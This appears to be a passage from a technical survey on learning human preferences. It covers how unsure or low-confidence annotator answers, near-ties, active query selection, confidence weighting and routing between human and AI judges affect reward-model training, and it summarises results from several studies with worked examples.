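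Holladay and colleagues asked people which of two lines was longer, so that there was a right answer to check against. They tried two labels for the button, "About Equal" and "I am not sure", because they expected the wording to affect how people performed. The results suggest that CLAUS needed fewer questions than algorithms that force a choice, with nearly the same accuracy.

Comparing line lengths is an ideal case for the method. Anyone can see both lines in full, and length is the only criterion, so an unsure answer almost certainly means that the lines are close in length. But when an annotator is unsure which of two medical answers is better, the difference in quality may be large, and CLAUS would record it as small.

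### Why close decisions matter

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider an emergency doctor who estimates the probability q that a patient is having a heart attack and treats the patient for one if q is at least c. The threshold c reflects how the doctor weighs the two kinds of mistake. With c = 0.2, the doctor considers leaving a heart attack untreated four times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

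The learner estimates c from the doctor's decisions. If the doctor treats a patient at q = 0.25 but not one at q = 0.15, c must lie between those two values. Patients who are certainly healthy or certainly having a heart attack don't help, because every threshold between 0 and 1 leads to the same decisions about them.

Laidlaw and Russell prove that the learner can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

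m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. To get within 0.05 with 95% probability, it needs 74 decisions if patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that p_c = 1. If close cases are a tenth as common, it needs 738. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. If there are no uncertain cases, no method can reliably find the threshold however many decisions it sees.

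The theorem extends to doctors who ignore some of the evidence, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If what the doctor ignores is known, the learner needs about the same number of decisions. Otherwise, the number can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is uncertain about the facts but always treats at q = 0.21 and never treats at q = 0.19. In contrast, the annotators in Bıyık and colleagues' model make more mistakes as two options get closer. The table compares the information gain, in bits, from one decision by Laidlaw and Russell's doctor and one by a noisier doctor, whose log odds of treating are 10 × (q − c).

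| Thresholds the learner considers equally likely | Patient's chance of a heart attack | Consistent doctor | Noisy doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 30% | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0.29 or 0.31 | 30% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 or 0.4 | 99% | 0 | less than 0.001 |

A learner gets almost no information from obvious cases, whether the doctor is consistent or noisy, so Laidlaw and Russell are right that it needs decisions near the boundary. It can keep asking a consistent doctor about closer and closer cases. With a noisy doctor, close cases are useful while the learner has only a rough estimate of the threshold, but they lose nearly all their value as the estimate improves.

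A question can therefore be easy for both the annotator and the learner, or for the annotator alone. The choice between a poem and gibberish is easy for everyone, including the learner. Bıyık and colleagues recommend questions like the choice between 2.5 and 7.5 metres per second, which is easy for the owner but hard for the robot to predict. This question is also close to the boundary in a sense, because the robot doesn't know which side the owner is on.

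Laidlaw and Russell's learner can't choose its questions, and they assume it has every patient's true probability, which they admit is rare. Their result is most relevant to cleaning a dataset. A developer who removed every case that people found hard could be left with thousands of labels and no way to find the threshold.

### Simulated annotators who admit indecision

An unsure button could make near-ties useful even with noisy annotators. Flanigan and Si tested this in simulations based on their model of indifference and conflict. The task is to choose one of five candidates, each described by five features. The person gives the features weights that add up to 1. The learner knows the features and estimates the weights by asking about pairs of candidates. Each time, it considers 50 random questions and asks the one with the highest estimated information gain.

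Flanigan and Si first measured the harm from forced answers. The learner assumed that the person always followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the simulated person used a different rule when indifferent or in conflict. Both indecision thresholds were 0.25. They measured the loss from the learned choices as a share of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

| What the person does when indecisive | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
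|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The estimated weights were also quite inaccurate. The sum of the five errors, which can't exceed 2, was between about 0.28 and 0.48. For people who followed their most important feature, the estimated weight on that feature was too high by 0.13 on average. When people picked candidates like themselves, the estimated weights shifted towards their own characteristics in 35 of 40 runs, and coin flips caused neither of these biases.

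So forced answers made typical decisions only slightly worse but made the worst decisions much worse. For an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, the worst case may matter more than the typical one, because optimisation favours outputs whose rewards are too high.

Flanigan and Si then compared learners that handle indecision differently. In the ideal forced-choice condition, the person follows the Bradley–Terry model even on the hardest pairs, exactly as the learner assumes. In the other conditions, the person can report indecision, and the learner either uses those answers or drops them. With both thresholds at 0.4, the results were:

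| Condition | Weight error after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Indecision reported and used | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced choice | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Indecision reported and dropped | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used indecision got its weight error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, which is few enough to ask a real person. Learning the thresholds along with the weights barely slowed it down.

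An unsure answer is so informative here because adding that option divides the possible weights into three ranges instead of two. Suppose the candidates differ on only two features, with A better by 1 on the first and B better by 0.5 on the second. Ignoring noise, a forced choice shows only whether the first feature's weight is above or below 0.33. With an unsure option and a threshold of 0.4, choosing A means the weight is above 0.54, choosing B means it is below 0.18, and an unsure answer means it is in between.

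The learner that dropped unsure answers did worst. At thresholds of 0.6, its weight error after 100 questions was 0.62, compared with 0.012 for the learner that used indecision. More data might not fix this, because the missing answers are not a random sample and the estimates may never converge to the true weights. The learner that dropped answers also kept asking questions that the person couldn't decide, probably because it doesn't update on a dropped answer, so similar questions still look informative. The learner that used indecision asked a mixture of questions that the person could and couldn't decide.

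Ideal forced choice did better than using indecision at the highest thresholds, where the person was indecisive about nearly everything. But Flanigan and Si consider this the least realistic version of forced choice, since it requires people who are almost always torn to resolve their indecision through unbiased, well-behaved noise.

They also caution that the simulated people report their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, whereas real people might press "unsure" to save effort. They add that the advantage may depend on active learning. If the questions were random, people might be unsure less often, or unsure about pairs that reveal less about their weights. Most preference datasets aren't collected with active learning, so the tenfold difference in error is a poor guide to what a developer would gain by adding an "unsure" button to an ordinary labelling form.

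### Predicting which questions annotators will skip

A learner can also use unsure answers to avoid getting more of them. In *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, Kazemi and colleagues (2018) model a user who answers a comparison only when quite sure. They propose this model as an alternative to repeating questions, which is often impractical.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to predict which pairs annotators will skip when comparing short clips of simulated robots. The method places every clip in an abstract space, then adjusts the positions so that clips people could tell apart are far from each other and clips in skipped pairs are close together. A second part of the training moves preferred clips towards each other and rejected clips towards each other. Without it, the method tended to overfit the small number of labels.

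The learner favours pairs of clips separated by distances at which earlier answers were usually clear, because the annotator should find these pairs easy to compare. From these, it chooses the pairs on which several reward models disagree most, since the disagreement shows that it needs the annotator's answer.

In most of the experiments, a script simulated the annotator and skipped a pair of clips if the difference in their total rewards was too small. For the results in the table, the threshold was half the average total reward for a clip of that length.

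| Task | Answerable questions, CLARIFY | Answerable questions, disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 69% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 16% |

A plain reward-model baseline got answers to 36–50% of its questions, so choosing questions by disagreement alone led the learner towards near-ties. That learner still trained better robots than the baseline on all nine tasks in the study. A few answers that the learner couldn't predict apparently helped more than many answers to other questions. At this threshold, CLARIFY did better than both on all nine tasks.

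Mu and colleagues also tried selecting only pairs at the distances where comparisons were most likely to be clear. The robot's success rate fell from 78% to 61% at turning the dial and from 68% to 49% at sweeping. This drop is the study's strongest evidence that easy questions aren't enough, and the researchers suggest it happened because the questions had become too similar.

They repeated the walking task with human labellers, using 100 labels in each of three runs per method. People answered 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of those chosen by disagreement alone, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors. The gap in accuracy was more convincing, with labels matching the true reward 87% of the time for CLARIFY and 67% for the other method. The robot trained on answers to CLARIFY's questions earned a total reward of 421, compared with 266 for the other method.

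The method assumes that people skip a pair because the clips are about equally good. Mu and colleagues checked this by varying the difference in reward between clips, and people answered more often and more accurately when the difference was larger. The assumption would be dangerous for text. If annotators skipped comparisons about number theory because they couldn't follow the proofs, the method would stop selecting those comparisons. The dataset would then be full of confident answers but have no information about number theory, where the responses may differ greatly in quality.

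Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Comparisons*, let annotators choose which comparison to answer. The annotator sees two pairs of outputs, says which pair is easier to compare, and then compares only that pair. If the easier pair is the one with the larger gap between its outputs, each question provides an easy comparison and some evidence of preference strength. But the annotator has to look at four outputs, which is quick with video clips and slow with 300-word answers. A pair can also be easier because the annotator knows more about the subject, and then the choice reflects knowledge instead of preference strength.

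### Active data collection for language models

Recent work on language models gives reasons to doubt that information gain is the right target. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing which two answers to label. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and a reward model estimated a range for each answer's reward. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The study therefore did not test how human annotators would respond to the chosen pairs.

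The researchers used each dataset to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the reward-model column uses RewardBench 2.

| Rule for choosing the two answers | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the pair whose winner is most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
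| Double Thompson Sampling: two answers that are both likely to be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS: a likely best answer and a likely worst one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB: the pair with the largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen: a large model's answer and a small one's, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With DPO, choosing uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random. For reward models, InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection, but the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise. The two rules that favor large gaps did well in both columns. 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by these rules produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 randomly chosen pairs.

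Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to noise, since comparing a strong answer with a weak one gives a clearer signal than comparing two strong ones. This explanation fits Double Thompson Sampling, which often paired two good answers. It is less convincing for InfoMax, which measures the width of the range of probabilities for the winner. If the score gap is between −0.1 and 0.1, the width is only 0.05, and if it is between −3 and 3, the width is 0.91. InfoMax would therefore avoid pairs already known to be nearly tied.

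The rules treat a pair with a gap between 2 and 3.5 differently. The reward model already predicts the winner with fairly high confidence, so the width is only 0.09 and InfoMax would skip the pair. DeltaUCB would choose it over the other two because its largest plausible gap, 3.5, is the highest of the three. DeltaUCB therefore sometimes selects pairs whose winner the reward model could have predicted, but it still produces a better dataset.

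A likely reason is that information gain measures how much a label would teach the learner about the reward, while DPO uses each pair as an example of what to do and what to avoid. A pair with a clear contrast can be a good example even if its label is predictable. DeltaQwen goes furthest in this direction, collecting no labels and assuming that the larger model's answer is better. It had the best DPO score in the table, but it was much worse than random selection for training a reward model and did poorly with two alternatives to DPO.

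Pairs with large gaps would have another advantage with human annotators, who find them easier to judge. But a reward model trained mostly on these pairs would have little evidence about close calls, which become more common as a chatbot improves. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem suggests that this lack of evidence would matter most for learning at what point people start to favor one consideration over another.

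*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a selection method with a guarantee on the number of labels it needs improved reward-model accuracy and the ability to pick the best of several answers. The researchers tested the method on existing preference datasets and synthetic data. Such tests can show that one selection of labels trains a better reward model than another, but the learner can't offer an unsure button to annotators who have already answered.

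## Discounting, dropping or re-asking unsure labels

A dataset builder can keep an unsure label, give it less weight in training, drop it, ask the question again, or send the comparison to a different judge, such as a specialist or an AI model. The choice depends on what the annotator recorded and why they were unsure.

| Label already collected | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A choice made with low confidence | The outputs are nearly equal | Keep it at full weight |
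| A choice made with low confidence | The annotator lacks the knowledge | Weight it down, and send the pair to a better-informed judge if the gap could be large |
| "Unsure" instead of a choice | The outputs are nearly equal | Keep it, and train with a model that includes ties |
| "Unsure" instead of a choice | The annotator lacks the knowledge | Drop the answer but keep the pair, and send it to a better-informed judge |
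| Either | Unknown | Ask better-informed judges about a sample of these pairs before choosing a rule for the rest |

If the better-informed judges mostly agree on the sample, the original annotators probably lacked relevant information. If the judges are also unsure or divided, then probably either the outputs are close in quality or the choice between them is a matter of taste.

### The bias from dropping unsure answers

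Dropping unsure answers can change the estimated gap, even though it looks neutral. For example, if A and B are nearly tied, with a true gap of 0.4, annotators who follow the Rao–Kupper model with a threshold η of 1 choose A 35% of the time, choose B 20% of the time and are unsure the other 45%. Dropping the unsure answers and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the rest gives an estimated gap of ln(0.354/0.198), or 0.58, which is 46% too large. Counting each unsure answer as half a vote for each side gives ln(0.578/0.422), or 0.32, which is 21% too small.

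For any true gap d, dropping the unsure answers of a Rao–Kupper annotator gives

estimated gap = ln[(1 + e^(d + η)) / (1 + e^(η − d))].

The excess is never more than η, but it is proportionally largest for near-ties. Under Davidson's model, the odds of A against B among the remaining answers are still e^d, so dropping unsure answers wastes data but causes no bias. In the near-tie, a Davidson annotator with ν = 1 is unsure 33% of the time, so the builder would need about 50% more answers to get the same number of choices. The table shows the estimated gaps under both models.

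| True gap | Rao–Kupper, dropped | Rao–Kupper, split evenly | Davidson, dropped | Davidson, split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 4.96 | 3.58 | 4.00 | 2.52 |

The bias does the most harm when annotators are more cautious about some topics than others. Suppose pairs on two topics have a true gap of 0.4, but η is 0.2 on the first topic and 2 on the second. Annotators will be unsure about 10% of the time on the first and 75% on the second. Dropping the unsure labels gives estimated gaps of 0.44 and 0.70, so the reward model would learn to give more weight to differences in quality on the topic annotators found harder to judge.

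Dropping unsure labels also changes which comparisons the dataset contains, because most comparisons have only one label and are removed with it. If half of the pairs are near-ties with a gap of 0.4, half are clear cases with a gap of 2, and annotators follow the Rao–Kupper model, near-ties will make up only 41% of the remaining pairs. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the learner that dropped unsure answers did worst.

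### Weighting labels down

A gentler option is to multiply each label's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 is ordinary training, and a weight of 0 drops the label. Whether this helps depends on why the annotator is unsure, as two examples show. In both, annotators have to choose and say whether they are sure.

In the first case, the true gap is 2. Half of the annotators can see the difference, pick the better output 88% of the time and say they are sure. The other half guess and say they are unsure. In the second case, the true gap is 0.4 and every annotator perceives it with some noise. They say they are unsure when the gap they perceive is between −1 and 1.

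| Weight on unsure labels | Estimated gap when unsure annotators are guessing (true gap 2) | Estimated gap when the outputs are close (true gap 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.58 |

Lowering the weight of unsure labels moves the first estimate towards the truth and the second away from it. In the near-tie, the confident choices favour A by 35 to 20, and the unsure ones by only 24 to 20. The unsure choices are the best evidence that the outputs are close, so a learner that discounts them will overestimate the gap between the outputs.

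If every label on a pair has the same weight, the weight doesn't change the best estimate for that pair alone. It only changes how much the pair influences a reward model that learns from many pairs. But in such a model, similar pairs act like repeated labels on one pair, so the bias in the table can return.

Another way to discount a label is to assume that the annotator's choice was noisier and multiply the gap by a reliability β below 1. This can give a very different estimate from weighting. Suppose unsure annotators split 60/40 on a pair. With a weight of 0.2, the estimated gap is still 0.4 but is less certain. With a β of 0.2, the same split implies a gap of 2. That is correct for laypeople comparing medical answers but five times too large for the goldfish poems. The reversal probabilities that Xu and colleagues estimate for each label carry the same risk.

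### Tests of confidence weighting

The clearest evidence from people is in *Accurate Integration of Crowdsourced Labels Using Workers' Self-reported Confidence Scores* (2013). Oyama, Baba and colleagues paid 100 crowdworkers to choose which of two names fitted the bird in each of ten photographs, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Workers with higher average confidence tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.455), but many were overconfident or underconfident.

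To allow for this, the method learns how often each worker reports high confidence when right and when wrong. Suppose a worker is right 70% of the time, and reports high confidence on 60% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. Her high-confidence answers are then right 78% of the time, and her other answers 61%. If another worker reports high confidence on 90% of his answers whether or not they are right, his confidence has no effect on the result. Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the method alternates between estimating those answers and estimating the workers' habits.

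With five or ten workers per photograph, using their confidence gave more accurate labels than a majority vote or the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method that estimates workers' error rates from their answers alone. With 50 workers, all the methods did about equally well. In a second experiment, with 120 general-knowledge questions, confidence helped when each question had about five answers, but a majority vote was just as good with ten. Preference datasets rarely have even five labels per pair, so they are in the range where confidence should help most.

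In the second experiment, the best results came from a simpler version of the method, which assumed that all workers used confidence in the same way. Oyama and colleagues suggest this was because average confidence varied less between workers than in the bird task. This explanation is doubtful because they had already converted each worker's scores to "high" or "low" around that worker's own median, which removes most differences in average confidence. The bird result is also based on only ten photographs.

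Theoretical work casts some doubt on the benefit of collecting confidence ratings. *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?* analyses tasks in which workers can skip questions, and finds that the best weights for combining their answers are the same whether or not they report confidence. Sorting confidence into categories adds noise to the estimates of workers' quality, so collecting it can even make the combined answers worse. Confidence ratings may help less in these tasks because skipping already removes many of the answers that would get a low rating.

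Both studies concern questions with correct answers, whereas *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (Zhang, Dao and colleagues, 2026) applies confidence ratings to preferences. Thirteen people compared 40 pairs of vibrations on a game controller and rated their confidence in each choice from 1 ("very unsure") to 5 ("very sure"). The researchers converted each rating to a noise level, from 9 for a rating of 1 down to 0.01 for a rating of 5. If one vibration is better by 1 unit, the model predicts that people will choose it 54% of the time at a rating of 1, 72% at a rating of 3 and almost always at a rating of 5 (ignoring a small allowance for other noise).

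After the 40 comparisons, the model correctly predicted 48 of 52 choices (92.3%) in a short test with four questions per participant. The questions were fairly easy, since three of the four compared the vibration the model rated highest with its lowest-rated or a middling one, and one of those three was a repeat with the order reversed. The study did not test the system without confidence ratings, so we can't tell whether the ratings helped.

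The simulation before the study also shows how easily the two meanings of low confidence can be confused. The simulated user always chose the better vibration and gave lower ratings when the two were closer in value. A rating of 1 was therefore reliable evidence of a near-tie, but the model treated it as a noisy answer compatible with almost any gap. The model still recovered the simulated preferences well, perhaps because 40 well-chosen comparisons were enough. Zhang, Dao and colleagues acknowledge that people may use the scale differently and that a single conversion from ratings to noise may not suit everyone.

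Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization has produced larger gains, but it uses no human confidence at all. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, first train a small language model on human labels for 30% of a dataset. The small model then labels the other 70%, and a larger model trains on those labels with the weight

w = 2 × [σ(gap between the small model's scores) − 0.5].

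A pair with a score gap of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.20, and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.76. The win rate is how often a separate reward model prefers the trained model's answer to the answer it gave before this training. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, the win rate was 72.3% with weighting, 68.5% when keeping only the most confident 30% of pairs, and 67.5% when keeping 40%. Weighting also doesn't require choosing a cutoff, which varied between datasets.

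The method beat training on human labels for the whole dataset in seven of eight comparisons, although every result comes from a single run. It also beat an earlier method that used a small model's labels without weights, by about 5 points on average. Some of that gain must come from better labels rather than the weights, because the earlier method trained its small model differently. In a comparison of training objectives, small models trained the new way matched 65% of human labels on average, compared with 55% for the earlier way. A fairer test of the weights kept the same small model and changed only the weighting formula. When the weights ran from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, the average score fell from 72.7% to 69.4%.

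The small model's "confidence" is its estimate of the utility gap, so this method discounts pairs the model predicts are close. By the reasoning above, that should distort a reward model's estimates for near-ties. But Afzali and colleagues were training a language model to write better answers, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* also found that pairs with a clear contrast are good for that purpose. Their results are good evidence for giving clear pairs more weight in this kind of training, but they provide very little evidence about how to treat a human annotator who reports being unsure.

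The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists weighting by human raters' confidence among the open problems it wants researchers to study. Its *Cognitive Science* research agenda divides the problem into two. Weighting within raters means discounting the choices a person was less sure about, and weighting between raters means discounting people whose confidence is poorly calibrated. The agenda assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory discover, so it covers annotators who lack knowledge better than it covers those who find two poems about equally good.

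### When to ask again

Instead of discounting a doubtful label, the builder can pay for a second label on the same comparison, but a label on a new comparison is usually a better use of the money. Suppose the learner gives equal odds to a gap of +2 and a gap of −2. The first forced choice provides 0.47 bits of information about the gap, and a second from an equally reliable annotator adds only 0.21. A label on a new comparison of the same kind would provide another 0.47.

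An unsure answer can change this. Suppose half of all pairs are exact ties and the other half have a gap of 2, with either output equally likely to be better. An expert's choice on a new pair gives 0.24 bits of information on average. The table shows how much it gives on a pair that a layperson has already called unsure.

| Why the layperson was unsure | Chance that the pair is a tie | Value of the expert's choice |
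|---|---|---|
| Saw a small or no difference (Rao–Kupper, η = 1) | 68% | 0.15 bits |
| Lacked the knowledge, on an average topic | 50% | 0.24 bits |
| Lacked the knowledge, on a topic where one output is always much better | 0% | 0.47 bits |

A second label is worth more than a new comparison only in the last row. Number theory could be a topic like this, since one proof may be right and the other wrong. The second label has to come from someone who can judge the proofs, because another layperson's answer would be worth only 0.028 bits.

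The calculation ignores the cost of producing comparisons. This is close to zero for chatbots, but it can be high if the outputs come from a physical robot or the prompts are rare. Repeated labels are also useful for more than estimating the gap. Builders need them to measure annotators' reliability, find out whether opinion is divided, and make a test set they can trust.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each of two answers. With the total fixed at 50,000 labels, they compared training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each to training on 50,000 pairs with one label each. A 9-billion-parameter judge's predictions matched the majority 87.1% of the time when it was trained on single labels and 83.1% when it was trained on repeated labels. With another model, the figures were 85.8% and 82.6%.

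These results favour new comparisons, but not decisively. The judges trained on single labels used reinforcement learning, while the others learned to imitate target answers, so the training method may explain some of the difference. All the labels also came from one AI model prompted to play different people. Real annotators' mistakes may be less regular, which would make repeated labels more useful.

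Repeated labels also improve accuracy less than simple probability suggests, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) collected about 5.5 ratings for each of 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. The majority was right 80.6% of the time, but a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time if raters' errors had been independent and every sentence equally hard.

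When few annotators have the relevant knowledge, simple majority voting makes poor use of their answers. Baba, in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, describes a remedy that counts votes on sets of questions instead of single ones. Suppose three experts are right 90% of the time and seven other people guess between two options. On a single question, the right answer gets an average of 6.2 votes out of 10. If each vote is instead for a combination of answers to three questions, the right combination gets an average of about 3.1 votes and no other gets more than about 1.1, because guessers rarely choose the same combination. But if the seven share a misconception, they will still outvote the experts.

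### Following the more confident person

If two annotators disagree, the builder could keep the more confident annotator's label. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, studied when such pooling works. Two people watched a pair of very brief displays, and each decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

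The results fitted a simple model. Each person's confidence is the strength of the signal they perceived, divided by their own noise. If their sensitivities are s₁ and s₂, the two confidences average s₁c and s₂c for a contrast of c, and each has a noise variance of 1. The pair adds them together, which gives an average of (s₁ + s₂)c and a noise variance of 2, so

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2.

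Two equally good observers therefore do 41% better together than apart. But if one is less than about 0.41 times as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member, because the weaker observer's confidence counts as much as the stronger one's. If the pair weighted each person's confidence by their sensitivity, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the better member's alone.

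| Weaker member's sensitivity (better member = 1) | Pair that adds up confidence | Pair that also weights by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

Bahrami and colleagues tested this by secretly adding visual noise to one person's display. Pairs then no longer beat their better member, and most pairs with a sensitivity ratio below 0.4 did worse than that member. In another experiment, pairs could share only their choices, not their confidence, and they did not beat their better member even though they learned the right answer after each trial. Pairs in a different group, who could talk but never learned the right answers, did beat their better member.

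The lesson for a dataset builder is to weight annotators by measured reliability as well as by confidence. The people in the experiment didn't know whose display was noisy, but a builder can use check questions to find out who is reliable.

Choosing the more confident person's answer can improve accuracy even when people don't talk to each other. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) gave the same kind of visual task to 38 people working alone and afterwards put them into 19 pairs. He rescaled everyone's confidence ratings so that habitually confident people wouldn't always be chosen, then took the more confident person's answer on each trial. These answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with an average of 67.8% for the better member of each pair. With groups of three, the figure rose to 71.9%.

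Following the more confident person fails when most people are wrong. Koriat also used comparisons of lines and shapes, including some chosen because they fool most people. On the comparisons that most people got right, following confidence raised accuracy from 82.5% for the better member of each pair to 85.9%. On those that most people got wrong, it lowered accuracy from 26.6% to 19.9%, and following the *less* confident person would have been better (31.9%). One of his examples is the capital of Australia, where the person who says Sydney is likely to be more confident than the one who says Canberra.

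Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident when the considerations that come to mind more consistently favour one answer. Other people draw on much the same considerations, so confidence tends to rise with an answer's popularity. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) calls the result amplification because following confidence strengthens the majority's tendency, whether it is right or wrong.

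If the same is true of people judging chatbot answers, weighting by confidence would push a reward model further towards whatever most annotators favour. That is useful when most of them notice a real mistake, but it would be harmful when most are impressed by a long answer with an invented citation, because the few who had doubts would lose influence. Where tastes differ, it could also make a popular style look better liked than it is.

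Asking the same person twice improves a label's accuracy less than asking someone else. Koriat repeated the lines and shapes tasks with the same people a week later and kept each person's more confident answer. On the comparisons most people got right, accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 82.5%. The same person's two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, compared with 0.02 for two different people, so the second attempt added little new evidence.

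### Routing between people and AI judges

The second judge can also be an AI model, whose answer is used unless a person is more likely to be right. Jain and colleagues applied this rule to their fact-checking task. Their AI model broke each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

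The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using human answers for those sentences, 15% of the total, and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3% (p = 0.012). This probably overstates the gain a little, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they measured it on, though a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

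Routing worked here because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the hard sentences. If people had found those sentences just as hard, routing would have gained nothing.

Jain and colleagues also gave the human raters AI help on the low-confidence sentences. Search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This help was most useful when the AI's own verdict was right, and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Also showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Unsure raters seem to stop checking once they see the AI's verdict.

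With several evidence-assisted raters per sentence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may be due to practice, because many raters could have taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced raters with no help brought the combined system to 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence made people worse (p = 0.004). A builder who relies on routing therefore needs to re-measure both the raters and the AI from time to time.

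The system used the AI's doubts but not the raters'. Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it and the analysis counted it as wrong. A system that used both could send a sentence to a specialist when the AI and the rater were both unsure.

Routing depends on calibration, which AI judges often lack. If a judge reports 90% confidence on pairs where it is right 60% of the time, it will keep pairs that should go to people. Li and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average difference between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A judge that stated its confidence without further training had an error of 0.118. Training it on single labels, with a reward that was highest for accurate probabilities, reduced the error to 0.088. Temperature scaling, which divides the judge's internal scores by one fitted number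 and takes much less compute, reduced it to 0.083. On a second model, training did better than temperature scaling (0.102 against 0.153).

Even the best of these judges is too imprecise for fine decisions about single pairs. Its predicted vote share typically differed from the share among ten labels by about 28 percentage points, though some of that difference is sampling error in the ten labels. On a separate set of human judgements, the same family of judges agreed with people 73.2% of the time.

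A probability of 50% also means different things in the two studies. For the fact-checker, it means the AI can't determine whether the sentence is true, and a person who can find out should check it. For a judge trained to predict people's votes, it may mean that half of all people would prefer each answer. In that case, asking one more annotator would only add one vote to an even split. To route preference comparisons well, the AI judge would have to report both the share of people it expects to prefer each answer and how uncertain it is about that share. People should get the pairs where that uncertainty is high.

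## Testing whether modelled unsureness helps

Every way of using unsure answers has a drawback, such as a form that takes longer to fill in or a more complicated model. A fair test has to show that spending the same money on ordinary comparisons would not have worked better.

### Equal time and shuffled ratings

The baseline should be forced choice with the same total annotation time, which usually means more labels than the method with confidence ratings gets. Suppose a forced choice takes two minutes and a confidence rating adds 15%, or 18 seconds. In 100 hours, annotators can make 3,000 forced choices or about 2,609 choices with ratings, so the baseline should get 15% more comparisons. A study that gave both methods 2,609 comparisons would give the baseline only about 87 hours.

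This is a fairly low bar, since 15% more data shrinks a standard error by only about 7%, but some signals still don't meet it. For an annotator who follows the Rao–Kupper model, an "unsure" button raises the information from one answer by 34% when the task is to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 2, but by only 10% when it is to tell +2 from −2. If the button also slowed people down by 15%, it would be worth having only in the first case. Agreement among four annotators, the best signal for ResponseRank, takes far more work because it requires four answers per comparison.

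Researchers should assign annotators to the two forms at random and measure how long they take on each. Asking people how sure they are may change what they choose, and people who press "unsure" to save effort will make a form look quicker than it is.

Even if the group with ratings performs better, the ratings may not be the reason. To check, researchers can keep every choice, shuffle the ratings among the comparisons, and train the same model again. The shuffled ratings have the same mix of high and low values but no information about individual comparisons. If the model does just as well, the gain came from something else, such as softer targets that made it less overconfident. Shuffling within each annotator's own answers is best, because shuffling across annotators also removes the information about who is generally confident, and that alone could cause a drop in performance.

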